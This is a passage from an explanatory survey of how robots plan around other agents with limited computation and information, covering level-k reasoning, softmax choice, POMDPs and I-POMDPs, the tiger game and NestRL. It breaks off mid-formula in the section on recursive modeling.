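# Planning around neighbouring agents with limited computation and incomplete information

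## The planning problem and the two ways a neighbour is limited

Planning around other agents means choosing actions when the outcome also depends on what someone else chooses. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor faces this problem whenever a nurse, a visitor or another robot comes the other way. Each of these is a neighbour, which is any other agent, human or machine, whose actions affect the robot in a shared workspace. Unlike a moving obstacle, a neighbour makes its own decisions. A common approach is to give the robot an agent model, a description of the neighbour that the robot uses to predict the neighbour's actions, and to plan against those predictions. But neighbours seldom know everything that matters, and they seldom work out their best move, so an agent model that ignores these limits will predict actions they do not take.

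### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots arrive on opposite sides of a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Each can Go or Wait, and they decide at the same moment. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. If only one goes, it gets 4 and the robot that waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0.

| Payoffs (robot, neighbour) | Neighbour goes | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
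| Robot waits | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for doorways, hallways and corridor crossings, where ordinary multi-robot navigation performs poorly. Some methods prioritise safety, meaning that no robots collide, and others prioritise liveness, meaning that every robot eventually gets through. The doorway payoffs reflect both concerns, with −10 for the crash and 0 for the standoff.

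A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. "Always wait" is a policy, and so is "go half the time". A belief is a probability distribution over what an agent does not know, which it updates as it observes. Here the robot does not know the neighbour's move, so let q be the probability it gives to the neighbour going. Going then has an expected payoff of −10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 14q, and waiting has an expected payoff of q. The best response to a prediction is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff given that prediction. Here, the best response is to go when q is below 4/15 and to wait when q is above it, so the robot should go only if it is at least 73% sure that the neighbour will wait.

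### Why equilibrium is a poor predictor

Game theory's usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The doorway problem has three. Two are called pure because neither robot randomises; one goes and the other waits. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 4/15, which leaves the other indifferent between going and waiting. This equilibrium performs poorly, since the robots collide 7% of the time and both stand still 54% of the time. Each earns 4/15 on average, less than the waiting robot earns in a pure equilibrium.

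The payoffs don't determine which of the three equilibria will occur. The two pure equilibria are mirror images, so computing both doesn't tell a robot whether to move. A traffic rule could select one, but the prediction would then come from the rule rather than the payoffs.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) splits equilibrium into two assumptions: players choose rationally given their beliefs, and their beliefs about one another are correct. The second assumption is hard to justify at a first meeting, when neither side has seen the other act. It also requires both sides to know what game they are playing. Suppose the neighbour has an urgent delivery, so waiting is worth −12 to it whatever the robot does. Its best response is then always to go, and a robot that relies on the ordinary payoffs and expects to have the next turn will drive into it.

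Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, rejected the idea that a robot should predict a person by solving the full game over time. The computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria when the robot and the person have different goals, and people do not make everyday decisions that way.

Experiments support the last point. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 games that, like the doorway, have two players with two actions each. The players got no feedback between games, so their choices resemble first encounters. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same data scores 100%, Nash equilibrium predictions scored 24%.

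Equilibrium does predict behaviour well in some settings, including market-entry experiments, which somewhat resemble the doorway problem. Players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Camerer and colleagues recount that the number of entrants comes close to the number the market can hold, even on the first try and without communication. But a planner at a doorway needs to know whether a particular neighbour will go, which it cannot learn from an accurate prediction of the total.

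### Limits of information and limits of computation

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms have. He named this idea bounded rationality two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The term now covers decision-making under limits of time, computation, memory or information, and applies to machines as well as people. In *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) pointed out that classical decision theory seems to require unlimited time, unlimited computing power and complete access to the environment, none of which an agent acting in real time has.

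Simon's phrase separates two kinds of limit, and they call for different agent models. Limits of information concern what the neighbour knows. A person coming round a corner may not see the robot, or may see it but not know whether it wants to go through the door or park beside it. In Dragan's formulation, each side has a goal that the other cannot observe directly. Researchers often group such private facts into the neighbour's type, which consists of the beliefs, goals and abilities that determine how it acts. For example, a robot with an urgent delivery is a different type from a robot without one.

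Limited computation restricts how the neighbour uses the information it has. It may evaluate only some of its options. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight for each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for moves that lead to clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies, he could cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

A neighbour may also look only a short way ahead. Dragan describes people taking a mug from a robot with whichever grip is most comfortable at that moment, although they then have to twist an arm or change grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that planned for this short horizon could hold the mug so that the comfortable grip was also a good one for the shelf. Telling the person where the mug has to go would not help, because they already know.

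The two kinds of limit can produce the same movement. A neighbour who walks straight into the doorway may not have seen the robot, or may have seen it and assumed that it would stop. A beep works well if the neighbour hasn't seen the robot, but it may not help if the neighbour expects the robot to stop. That expectation reflects a third computational limit, how deeply the neighbour reasons about the robot's reasoning, which economists have measured with a guessing game.

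### Depth of reasoning

Each player in the game picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who picks without thinking about the others will choose 50 on average. A player who expects this should pick 33, two thirds of 50. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 should pick 22, and one more step gives 15. Each further step brings the number closer to 0, the only Nash equilibrium, but no finite number of steps reaches it.

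This is level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 agent ignores the others and a level-k agent best-responds to level k − 1. The levels differ in what a player realises about other people. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) quotes a message from a level-1 player who expected the others to "go for a number of about 50–55" and proposed 35, without considering that they might be calculating too. A level-2 player realises that others best-respond, and a level-3 player realises that others may have realised it.

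Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions. The first-round average was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most about a tenth showed three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess, given everyone's choices, was about 25, so a player who had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

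Inferring a player's level from the number they chose requires a guess about where they started. Someone who expects an average of 60 reaches 40 in one step and 27 in two, but 27 falls between the first two levels for a player who starts from 50, which are 33 and 22. Nagel tested 100 as the starting point and found that 50 fit the choices better, but this result is about the group and is only weak evidence of where any one player started.

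Each group played four rounds and saw the results in between. By the last round the session averages had dropped to between 3 and 17, but Nagel concluded that players had not learned to think further ahead. The most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, remained two steps throughout. Most players changed their guess in the direction that would have done better the round before, a pattern that fitted 73% of the adjustments. A person who meets the same robot at the same door every morning may improve in the same way, without forming a deeper theory of the robot.

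Level-k has an odd feature, which is that everyone above level 0 believes that all the others are exactly one step behind. Camerer and colleagues replaced this with a cognitive hierarchy, in which an agent at level k responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k agent knows the relative shares of the levels below its own and overlooks everyone at its own level or higher. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data the estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, and for 60 other games the median was 1.55. The authors recommended 1.5 as a general-purpose value.

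Estimates vary considerably around that average. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the game, it roughly doubled when the experimenters raised the stakes from $1 to $4. Depth of reasoning therefore seems to depend on who is playing and how much is at stake, so a robot cannot treat it as fixed across people and situations.

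### Depth at the doorway

If a level-0 neighbour goes or waits at random, going has an expected payoff of −3 and waiting 0.5, so a level-1 agent waits. A level-2 agent therefore goes, because it expects the other to wait, and a level-3 agent waits, because it expects the other to go. The predicted action changes with every level, so an error of just one level can be serious. If a robot mistakes a level-2 neighbour for a level-1 neighbour, it will expect the neighbour to wait, and both will go.

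The cognitive hierarchy model gives steadier predictions. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 agent believes its neighbour is level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. Of these two, only level 0 goes, and only half the time, so the level-2 agent puts the chance that its neighbour goes at 0.2. This is below the 4/15 threshold, so it goes. A level-3 agent also accounts for level-2 neighbours, which raises its estimate to 0.45, so it waits, as does every higher level. Across the population, 36% of agents go. This is above the threshold, so a robot that knows nothing else about its neighbour should wait.

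These predictions depend on τ, whose value is disputed. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, refitted the same model to ten data sets and estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended value. This changes what a level-2 agent does at the doorway. With τ = 0.55, it thinks most agents below it choose at random, estimates a 0.32 chance that its neighbour will go, and waits, as does every other agent above level 0.

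Part of the gap may come from the model. It allows no mistakes above level 0, so any slip by a higher-level player counts as evidence of a level-0 player and lowers the estimated average. The choice of games also matters. Camerer and colleagues left three games out of one data set when they estimated a common τ, because including them would have pushed it to zero. The safer reading is that people reason a step or two about each other, often less, and that a model also needs to allow for mistakes.

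### Choices that are only roughly best

The usual way to make that room is the softmax rule, also called quantal or logit response. An agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′))

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β (some authors write λ) measures how strongly the agent's choices favour higher payoffs. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and every action is equally likely. As β grows, the choice approaches a best response. In between, the agent makes cheap mistakes often and costly ones rarely.

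The doorway shows how much hangs on β. Suppose the neighbour is a level-1 agent, for whom going is worth −3 and waiting 0.5.

| β of the neighbour | Chance that it goes | Robot's payoff from going | Robot's payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 41% | −1.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3% | 3.6 | 0.03 |

The robot should switch from waiting to going once β passes about 0.29. To choose an action, it therefore needs to know both that the neighbour reasons one level deep and how reliably the neighbour acts on that reasoning. As Wright and Leyton-Brown note, multiplying every payoff by a constant changes the predicted choices, so a β estimated in one setting does not carry over to another with a different payoff scale.

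Noise and shallow reasoning are separate limitations. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models from the literature, and the best predictor combined levels of reasoning with softmax choice, ahead of models with only one of the two. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in their larger set of games, where a model with level-1 reasoning, softmax noise and risk aversion scored 82%, compared with 24% for Nash equilibrium on the same scale.

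Keeping everyone at level 2 but letting the amount of noise vary from game to game raised the score to 96%. People chose less reliably in games that were harder to work out, and took longer over them. A value of β that a robot measures at a quiet doorway may therefore be too high for the same person at a crowded junction. The softmax rule describes errors without explaining them, though one line of work derives a similar formula from the information processing that a decision requires.

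### Planning when the neighbour's type is hidden

A robot usually has to act before it knows its neighbour's level, β or goal. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief over the possible states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and follows a policy that maps beliefs to actions to maximise expected total reward.

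At the doorway, the hidden state can be the neighbour's level. If the robot thinks level 1 (which waits) and level 2 (which goes) are equally likely, its best action is to wait, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Suppose it can first watch the neighbour approach for a second, and that level-1 agents slow down 80% of the time and level-2 agents 20%. If the neighbour slows, the chance that it will go falls to 0.2, and the robot should go, for an expected payoff of 1.2. If the neighbour keeps its speed, that chance rises to 0.8, and the robot should wait, for an expected payoff of 0.8. The two cases are equally likely, so watching first raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.0. Solving the POMDP includes this gain automatically, because the policy covers what the robot will do after each possible observation.

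Planning this way is also limited by the robot's own computation. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, show that best-responding to a mixture of levels over time means solving a POMDP, a problem that is undecidable in general. They propose solving the far easier problem in which the level is known, once for each level, and averaging the results according to the robot's belief about the neighbour's level, though they had not yet tested this in experiments. This shortcut treats the uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next step, so it gives the robot no reason to pause and watch the neighbour approach. The problem becomes harder when the neighbour is also watching the robot, because the hidden state then has to include the neighbour's beliefs about the robot.

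## Two listeners and a tiger: planning over what the other agent believes

The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, extends the POMDP to neighbours that also observe the robot. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced it in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, adding belief updates and planning over time to the Recursive Modeling Method, an earlier scheme for nested models. A robot that plans this way keeps a single belief over pairs, each made up of a physical state and a model of its neighbour. Each pair is called an interactive state. At the doorway, one interactive state might be "the neighbour is two metres away and expects the robot to stop".

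### Models of the neighbour

The models are either subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model predicts actions without attributing beliefs or goals to the neighbour. The simplest gives every action the same probability. A more powerful one is a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between a few internal states as observations arrive and acts according to its current state. An intentional model treats the neighbour as a rational planner. It consists of a type and the assumption that the neighbour always picks a best action for that type.

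In an I-POMDP, a neighbour's type consists of its belief and its frame. The frame is everything else that defines its planning problem: its actions, its possible observations and their reliability, the effects of actions on the world, its rewards, and its optimality criterion, which sets how many steps ahead it counts rewards and how it weighs later ones. The belief changes with every observation, while the frame stays fixed. For example, a nurse's destination is part of her frame, and her opinion about whether the robot has noticed her is part of her belief.

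The robot has to keep a distribution over the neighbour's possible beliefs, because their average can mislead it. At the doorway, the neighbour should go if it thinks the robot will go with probability below 4/15, or about 27%. Suppose the robot thinks the neighbour is equally likely to put this probability at 10% or at 50%. The neighbour goes if its estimate is 10% and waits if it is 50%, so a robot that goes has a 50% chance of meeting it in the doorway. The robot should therefore wait, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If it used the average of 30%, it would predict that the neighbour waits, and would go, for an expected payoff of −3.

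Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change or observe another's model. The robot can slow down where the neighbour will see it, and the neighbour may then revise its belief, but the robot cannot set that belief. It also has to infer the belief from what the neighbour does.

### The belief update

After each step the robot revises its belief about the physical state s and the neighbour's type θ. Primes mark values after the step, a is the pair of actions, a_j is the neighbour's part of it, and o_i and o_j are what the robot and the neighbour observe:

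b′(s′, θ′) = c · Σ_(s, θ) b(s, θ) · Σ_(a_j) P(a_j | θ) · T(s, a, s′) · O_i(s′, a, o_i) · Σ_(o_j) O_j(s′, a, o_j) · τ(θ, a_j, o_j, θ′)

The calculation starts from b(s, θ), the robot's old belief, and includes only old types with the same frame as θ′. P(a_j | θ) is the probability that a neighbour of type θ takes action a_j, which the robot finds by solving the neighbour's planning problem. The neighbour's best actions are equally probable, and all others have probability zero. T is the probability that the two actions together turn s into s′. O_i is the probability of what the robot then observed, so states and actions that explain the observation well get more weight.

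The last sum has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP. The robot does not know what the neighbour observed, so it considers every possible observation and weights each by its probability, O_j. For each one, it works out how the neighbour would have updated its belief. The factor τ is 1 if that update leads to the belief contained in θ′, and 0 otherwise. The constant c scales the results so that they add up to 1.

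The robot therefore runs the neighbour's belief update inside its own. If the neighbour also models the robot, that inner update contains another one.

### The tiger game

The tiger game is a standard puzzle in POMDP research. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

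With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is sure enough where the tiger is. If it puts probability p on the tiger being on the left, opening the right door has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This beats the −1 for listening when p is above 0.9. By symmetry, the agent should open the left door when p is below 0.1. One growl from the left raises p from 0.5 to only 0.85, where opening the right door has an expected payoff of −6.5.

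Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi added a second agent. Agent i plans, and agent j is its neighbour. Each hears its own growls and earns payoffs that don't depend on what the other does. But when either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and everything both have learned about its position becomes useless. Agent i also hears, with 90% accuracy, a creak from the door j opens or silence if j listens.

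Suppose both start at 50:50, i knows this about j, and both listen. Before taking its own growl into account, i considers four cases.

| Tiger | j heard | j's belief in left | Before i's growl | After i hears left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

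When i hears a growl on the left, it multiplies the first two rows by 0.85 and the last two by 0.15, then rescales. The first two rows add up to 0.85, which is i's belief that the tiger is on the left. The first and third rows add up to 0.745, the probability that j also assigns 0.85 to the left. With probability 0.255, j heard a growl on the right and assigns only 0.15 to the left.

Agent i can't tell which growl j heard, but it can predict what j will do. j's possible beliefs, 0.85 and 0.15, both lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so j will listen again. This holds with one move left, and j has even more reason to listen when more moves remain, because it can use what it hears.

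A second round of listening sharply changes i's prediction of what j will do. If i hears the left growl again, it becomes 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left door. Agent j has also heard two growls by now. If they agreed, j is also 97% sure and will open a door on its last move. If they disagreed, j is back at 50:50 and will listen. Agent i therefore expects j to open the right door with 70% probability, open the left door with 4% and listen with 26%. If i listens a third time, j will probably move the tiger first. Opening the right door immediately is worth 6.7 to i on average.

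### An explicit model or a noise model

Treating j as noise takes less computation. An ordinary POMDP can include a fixed chance that something disturbs the tiger at each step, without representing who does it or why. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used a 10% chance for each door and 80% for neither. These probabilities are correct for a neighbour with one move left whose belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, since a tenth of that range lies beyond each threshold.

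The noise model is inaccurate because it keeps the chance that j opens a door at 20% in every round. In the example above, that chance is zero in the first two rounds and 75% in the third. An agent using the noise model trusts its first growl less by the time it hears the second, because it thinks the tiger might have moved in between. After two growls from the left, it believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.95 instead of 0.97, and it values opening the right door at 4.8 instead of 6.7.

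An agent using the noise model also learns less from the creaks. Suppose i listens in the third round and hears the right door creak. Starting from its 70% prediction, i becomes 98% sure that j opened that door. The noise-model agent, starting from a fixed 10%, would be only 67% sure. In the policy that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed, i also treats a creak as a sign that the tiger has probably moved and that j, having lost its information, will not open a door for two steps. Two matching growls are then enough for i to open the other door, even if this contradicts its original belief.

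How much an explicit model helps depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's calculations, the two approaches were equally good with one move to go. With two moves, the I-POMDP was better only because it accounted for how many moves j had left. Tracking j's beliefs began to help with three moves to go. In one case, i started with no idea what j believed and heard a growl from the left. It could then predict with 97% confidence that j would listen, whereas the noise model fixed that probability at 80%.

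In *Interactive POMDP Lite*, Hoang and Low (2013) made a similar comparison at a simulated road intersection, a 7 × 7 grid where an autonomous car heading north had to cross the path of a human-driven car heading east. The penalty was 1 for each step of delay and 100 for an accident. One version of the autonomous car treated the other car's movements as random noise, and two others predicted its choices using one or two levels of reasoning. Over 800 crossings, both predicting versions had lower average penalties than the noise version. But the "human" driver was a script that favoured the actions least likely to cause an accident if the autonomous car moved at random, which is close to the behaviour the predicting versions expected. The result shows that a roughly correct model of the other driver works better than treating it as noise, but the experiment didn't test an incorrect model.

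A planner can also use both. Sonu and Doshi, in *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, studied problems where an agent infers its neighbour's actions from their effects. The agent can learn little this way if it does not know the physical state well. Their planner therefore begins as if it were acting alone, using a fast POMDP method, and switches to the explicit model once it knows more about the state. A robot in a corridor, for example, would locate the door and the people before working out what each person believes.

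### The cost of nesting

Agent i in the tiger game models j's belief about the tiger but assumes that j does not model i. The definition also allows i to consider what j thinks i believes, and so on without end. With infinite nesting, a computer can approach the correct belief update but never reach it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore defined finitely nested I-POMDPs. A type at nesting level 0 has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 type also has beliefs about the other agent's level-0 models, a level-2 type also considers level-1 models, and so on.

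I-POMDP levels are numbered differently from those in level-k reasoning. A level-0 agent in level-k reasoning ignores the others and need not plan at all, whereas a level-0 type in an I-POMDP already plans optimally, treating the others' actions as noise. If that noise is uniformly random, the level-0 type behaves like the level-1 agent of the guessing game.

Finite nesting lets the robot solve the problem from the bottom up. It solves the level-0 POMDPs first, uses their predicted actions to solve those at level 1, and continues to the top. With M models at each level and l levels, it must solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. Ten models per level mean about 100 POMDPs for two levels and 10,000 for four. Each POMDP is also hard to solve. The general problem is undecidable, and limiting the horizon makes it decidable but still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can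 solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

Modelling the other agent at more levels can still be worthwhile. In *Scalable Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems*, Sonu (2015) computed finite-state controllers for the tiger game at levels 1 to 4, and the higher levels eventually earned more. They also took longer, and when the algorithm finished the lower levels first, the level-4 controller took more than 500 seconds to begin improving. Sonu tested the controllers against the highest-level controller computed for the other agent, so the gain applies to a neighbour that reasons as the planner expects.

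### Meeting a deeper reasoner

An agent with finite nesting cannot represent a neighbour that reasons more deeply than the agent's highest-level model. For example, the robot watches its neighbour approach the doorway, then goes if the neighbour slows and waits if it keeps its speed. A neighbour that knows this rule can keep its speed every time, so the robot always waits and gets 1 while the neighbour gets 4. The robot predicts correctly each time, so its belief update never reveals a problem. It has no model in which the neighbour keeps its speed because the robot is watching.

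Adding a level leaves the same problem at the next level, because the neighbour could add one too. An agent that was optimal against everyone would have to model neighbours that model it in full, including this calculation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such an agent to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also arise from self-reference.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial defence. The agent checks whether its opponent's behaviour is anomalous under its own models. If so, it concludes that the opponent is deceiving it, even though it can't work out how, and switches to a separate policy that threatens the opponent with a loss. This reduced exploitation by deeper reasoners and made the outcomes more equal in both a zero-sum game and a game with partly shared interests. But at the doorway, the obvious threat is to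 go anyway, which makes both robots lose 10. A hospital could hardly accept a robot that risks collisions to enforce its turn, so the robot would need a milder penalty, such as blocking the door for a while.

### What a type leaves out

Types are good at describing what a neighbour knows and wants. They can also express two computational limits, a short planning horizon and a low nesting level. Within those limits, though, an intentional model assumes that the neighbour always finds its best action, so it cannot represent a nurse who knows exactly where the robot is going but has no time to think about it.

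Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that behaviour may also depend on processor speed and available memory. They add that including these factors in a "complete" type would make predictions more accurate but the model more complex. They left this for later work.

A modeller can work around this gap in two ways. If they already know how a hurried neighbour behaves, they can write that behaviour down as a subintentional model, although this doesn't predict what the neighbour would do with more time or a different goal. They can also allow for mistakes, without explaining them, by replacing P(a_j | θ) with the softmax rule and a finite β. The rest of the belief update stays the same.

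### Assuming that the neighbour sees everything

The robot's limited computation is a more immediate obstacle. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) replaced the full belief with a limited set of samples. Hoang and Low point out that this makes the belief manageable, but the number of possible policies still grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

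Hoang and Low simplified the problem itself. They first described the idea in *Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012) and developed it the next year as I-POMDP Lite. It assumes that the neighbour can see the whole physical state and believes that the robot can too. The robot therefore doesn't have to track the neighbour's beliefs about the state, and can work out in advance what the neighbour would do in each state. It predicts the neighbour's behaviour as a mixture of reasoning levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, then solves an ordinary POMDP with these predictions built in. The computation needed to predict the neighbour grows in proportion to the number of levels and the planning horizon, whereas in the full I-POMDP it grows exponentially.

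Hoang and Low argued that the assumption is reasonable when the neighbour is a person with better senses than the robot, or when underestimating the neighbour would be dangerous. They tested I-POMDP Lite in competitive games with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 possible observations. It planned ten steps ahead in 24 seconds. The full I-POMDP, solved with what they considered the best available approximation, took about three minutes to plan two steps ahead and ran out of memory at three steps.

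| Average total reward | Opponent with limited sensing | Opponent that sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, 2 steps ahead | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP Lite, 10 steps ahead | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The first opponent exactly fits the I-POMDP's assumption, and the second exactly fits that of I-POMDP Lite. I-POMDP Lite outscored the I-POMDP even against the first opponent, which didn't fit its assumption. Its longer horizon explains only part of this, since it also scored 15.2 when it looked one step ahead. Hoang and Low suggest that when sensors are fairly accurate, an opponent that sees everything behaves much like one that sees most things.

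In the tiger game, poor sensing can keep an agent from correcting a false assumption about the other agent. If i assumes that j knows where the tiger is, it will expect j to open the prize door at every step. It will also expect the tiger to move each time, so it can't use the growls it heard earlier to locate the tiger. Its belief about the tiger's location could then never get past 0.85, so i would keep listening and never open a door, losing 1 per step. Hearing no creaks would not change its assumption about j, because i has ruled out the possibility that j is listening and must explain each silence as a creak that it failed to hear.

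Hoang and Low also proved that the loss from mispredicting the neighbour is at most proportional to the size of the prediction error. With the settings of the experiment above, the bound is about 55,000 times the product of the error and the largest single payoff, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20 times that payoff. The bound is therefore informative only when the predicted probabilities are wrong by less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

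### Searching only where it matters

Nested Monte Carlo tree search can plan without assuming that the neighbour sees everything. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of actions and observations by simulating many possible futures from the current situation, and it simulates promising branches most often. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a nested version that builds one tree for each nesting level. Each tree approximates the best policy for an agent reasoning at that level, and the tree above uses it to predict the neighbour. The planner examines only the situations that matter given its current belief. In the tiger game, it would spend little time on the possibility that j is certain of the tiger's position before anyone has listened.

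In Schwartz's experiments, the method found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, up to 50 times faster. It also handled a problem with more than 88,000 states and reasoned to greater depths than earlier methods could. Its remaining weakness, which Schwartz acknowledges, is that it assumes the neighbour reasons at one particular level. An error of even one level can be serious, as in the doorway example.

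### Learning to lead a partner who follows

Another approach is to train an agent with partners at each level instead of computing the nested beliefs. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) did this with a nesting level of two, for an AI that has to work with people. The paper tested the approach in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They can make any of three salads, but every salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and neither cook can cross over. The cooks cannot talk, so they have to settle on the same salad by watching each other.

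The level-0 cooks are scripts, each of which always makes the same salad. Level-1 cooks learn to work with these scripts through reinforcement learning, and the level-2 cook then learns to work with ten level-1 cooks whose policies are fixed. A neural network with memory replaces the explicit belief update by summarising what has happened so far.

The level-1 cooks learned to wait for their scripted partner to commit to a salad first, and did so in 86% of episodes. That works with a partner that always leads, but two such cooks are likely to wait for each other, like two level-1 robots at the doorway. The level-2 cook learned to commit first, which it did in 80% of episodes. It could also follow, and the pair succeeded 83% of the time when its partner committed first, compared with 89% when the level-2 cook did.

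The researchers then paired the agents with level-1 cooks that none of them had met in training. The same learning method succeeded 63% of the time when trained only against the scripts and 82% of the time with the extra level of nested training. Five other learning methods also improved, one of them from 35% to 92%. The gain thus comes mainly from the choice of training partners and does not depend on a particular network design.

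Two adaptive agents trained together tend to develop private conventions. Agents trained this way succeeded every time with their own partner but only 19% of the time with others. Freezing the lower level prevents the two agents from developing such conventions together.

In a harder version, each partner could make only two of six salads, and the level-2 cook had to find out which. It succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for the other methods. This comparison is less controlled, because the other methods did not receive nested training here. The level-2 cook sometimes picked up an ingredient and held it to see how its partner reacted. Partners responded after about 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not. But this probing rarely led to success after an unsuitable first choice. The cook then switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time, and only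 21% of those episodes succeeded. It did well mostly because its first choice suited the partner in 87% of episodes.

Biswas and colleagues also tried a language model, GPT-6.1, with no training for the task. When its partner could make every salad, it succeeded 89% of the time, more often than NestRL. When partners had different abilities, its success rate fell to 33%, although it rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A language model seems to need more time to learn what its partner can do than to take the lead.

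Finally, 25 people played with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest of the other methods under its original training. They delivered the salad in 80% of episodes with NestRL and 52% with PACE. Success with NestRL rose over the five episodes of a round, while success with PACE barely changed. On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL's ability to adapt at 4.4 and PACE's at 2.6. PACE with nested training had matched NestRL with simulated partners, but the study did not test that version with people, so these differences may again come more from the training partners than from the method.

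Biswas and colleagues stopped at two levels, so their experiments don't show whether a third would help. They also acknowledge that people may adapt without reasoning about their partner's reasoning, as Nagel's players seemed to do between rounds. Such a partner may follow a confident leader just as a level-1 cook does, but for a different reason, so the two could behave differently as soon as the leader changes its plan.

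## Pursuers and wildfire crews: choosing which neighbours to model and how deeply

A robot may have to act before it finishes modelling its neighbours. The number of nested models grows with every level of reasoning and every extra neighbour, and many of them don't affect what the robot should do. If a nurse is about to turn down another corridor, the robot doesn't need to work out whether she expects it to stop. In *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, Vidal and Durfee (1995) gave agents a rule for computing only the models likely to change their next action. In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020) studied crews of up to 50 firefighters in which each agent models only a sample of the others.

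### Nested payoff matrices

Vidal and Durfee started from the Recursive Modeling Method, the forerunner of the I-POMDP. In this method, an agent has a matrix of the payoffs it expects from each combination of everyone's actions. To predict a neighbour's action, it attaches a second matrix with the neighbour's payoffs. If it also knows something about how the neighbour models others, it attaches more matrices below that one. The matrices form a tree with the agent's own at the root.

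Each branch ends where the agent's knowledge runs out, and there the agent assumes a "zero knowledge" strategy, which gives every action the same probability. It then works back up the tree, finding the best response at each matrix, until it reaches its own action at the root. Unlike an I-POMDP, the method chooses only the next move, and the agent builds a new tree for each move.

Each extra layer moves the agent up one step in level-k reasoning, where level 0 means choosing uniformly at random. At the doorway, a robot that uses only its own matrix is at level 1 and waits. If it adds the neighbour's matrix, it expects the neighbour to wait, so it goes.

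### When a deeper model is worth computing

Vidal and Durfee call the addition of one matrix an expansion. They define its gain as

gain = P(new action, new prediction) − P(old action, new prediction) − time cost

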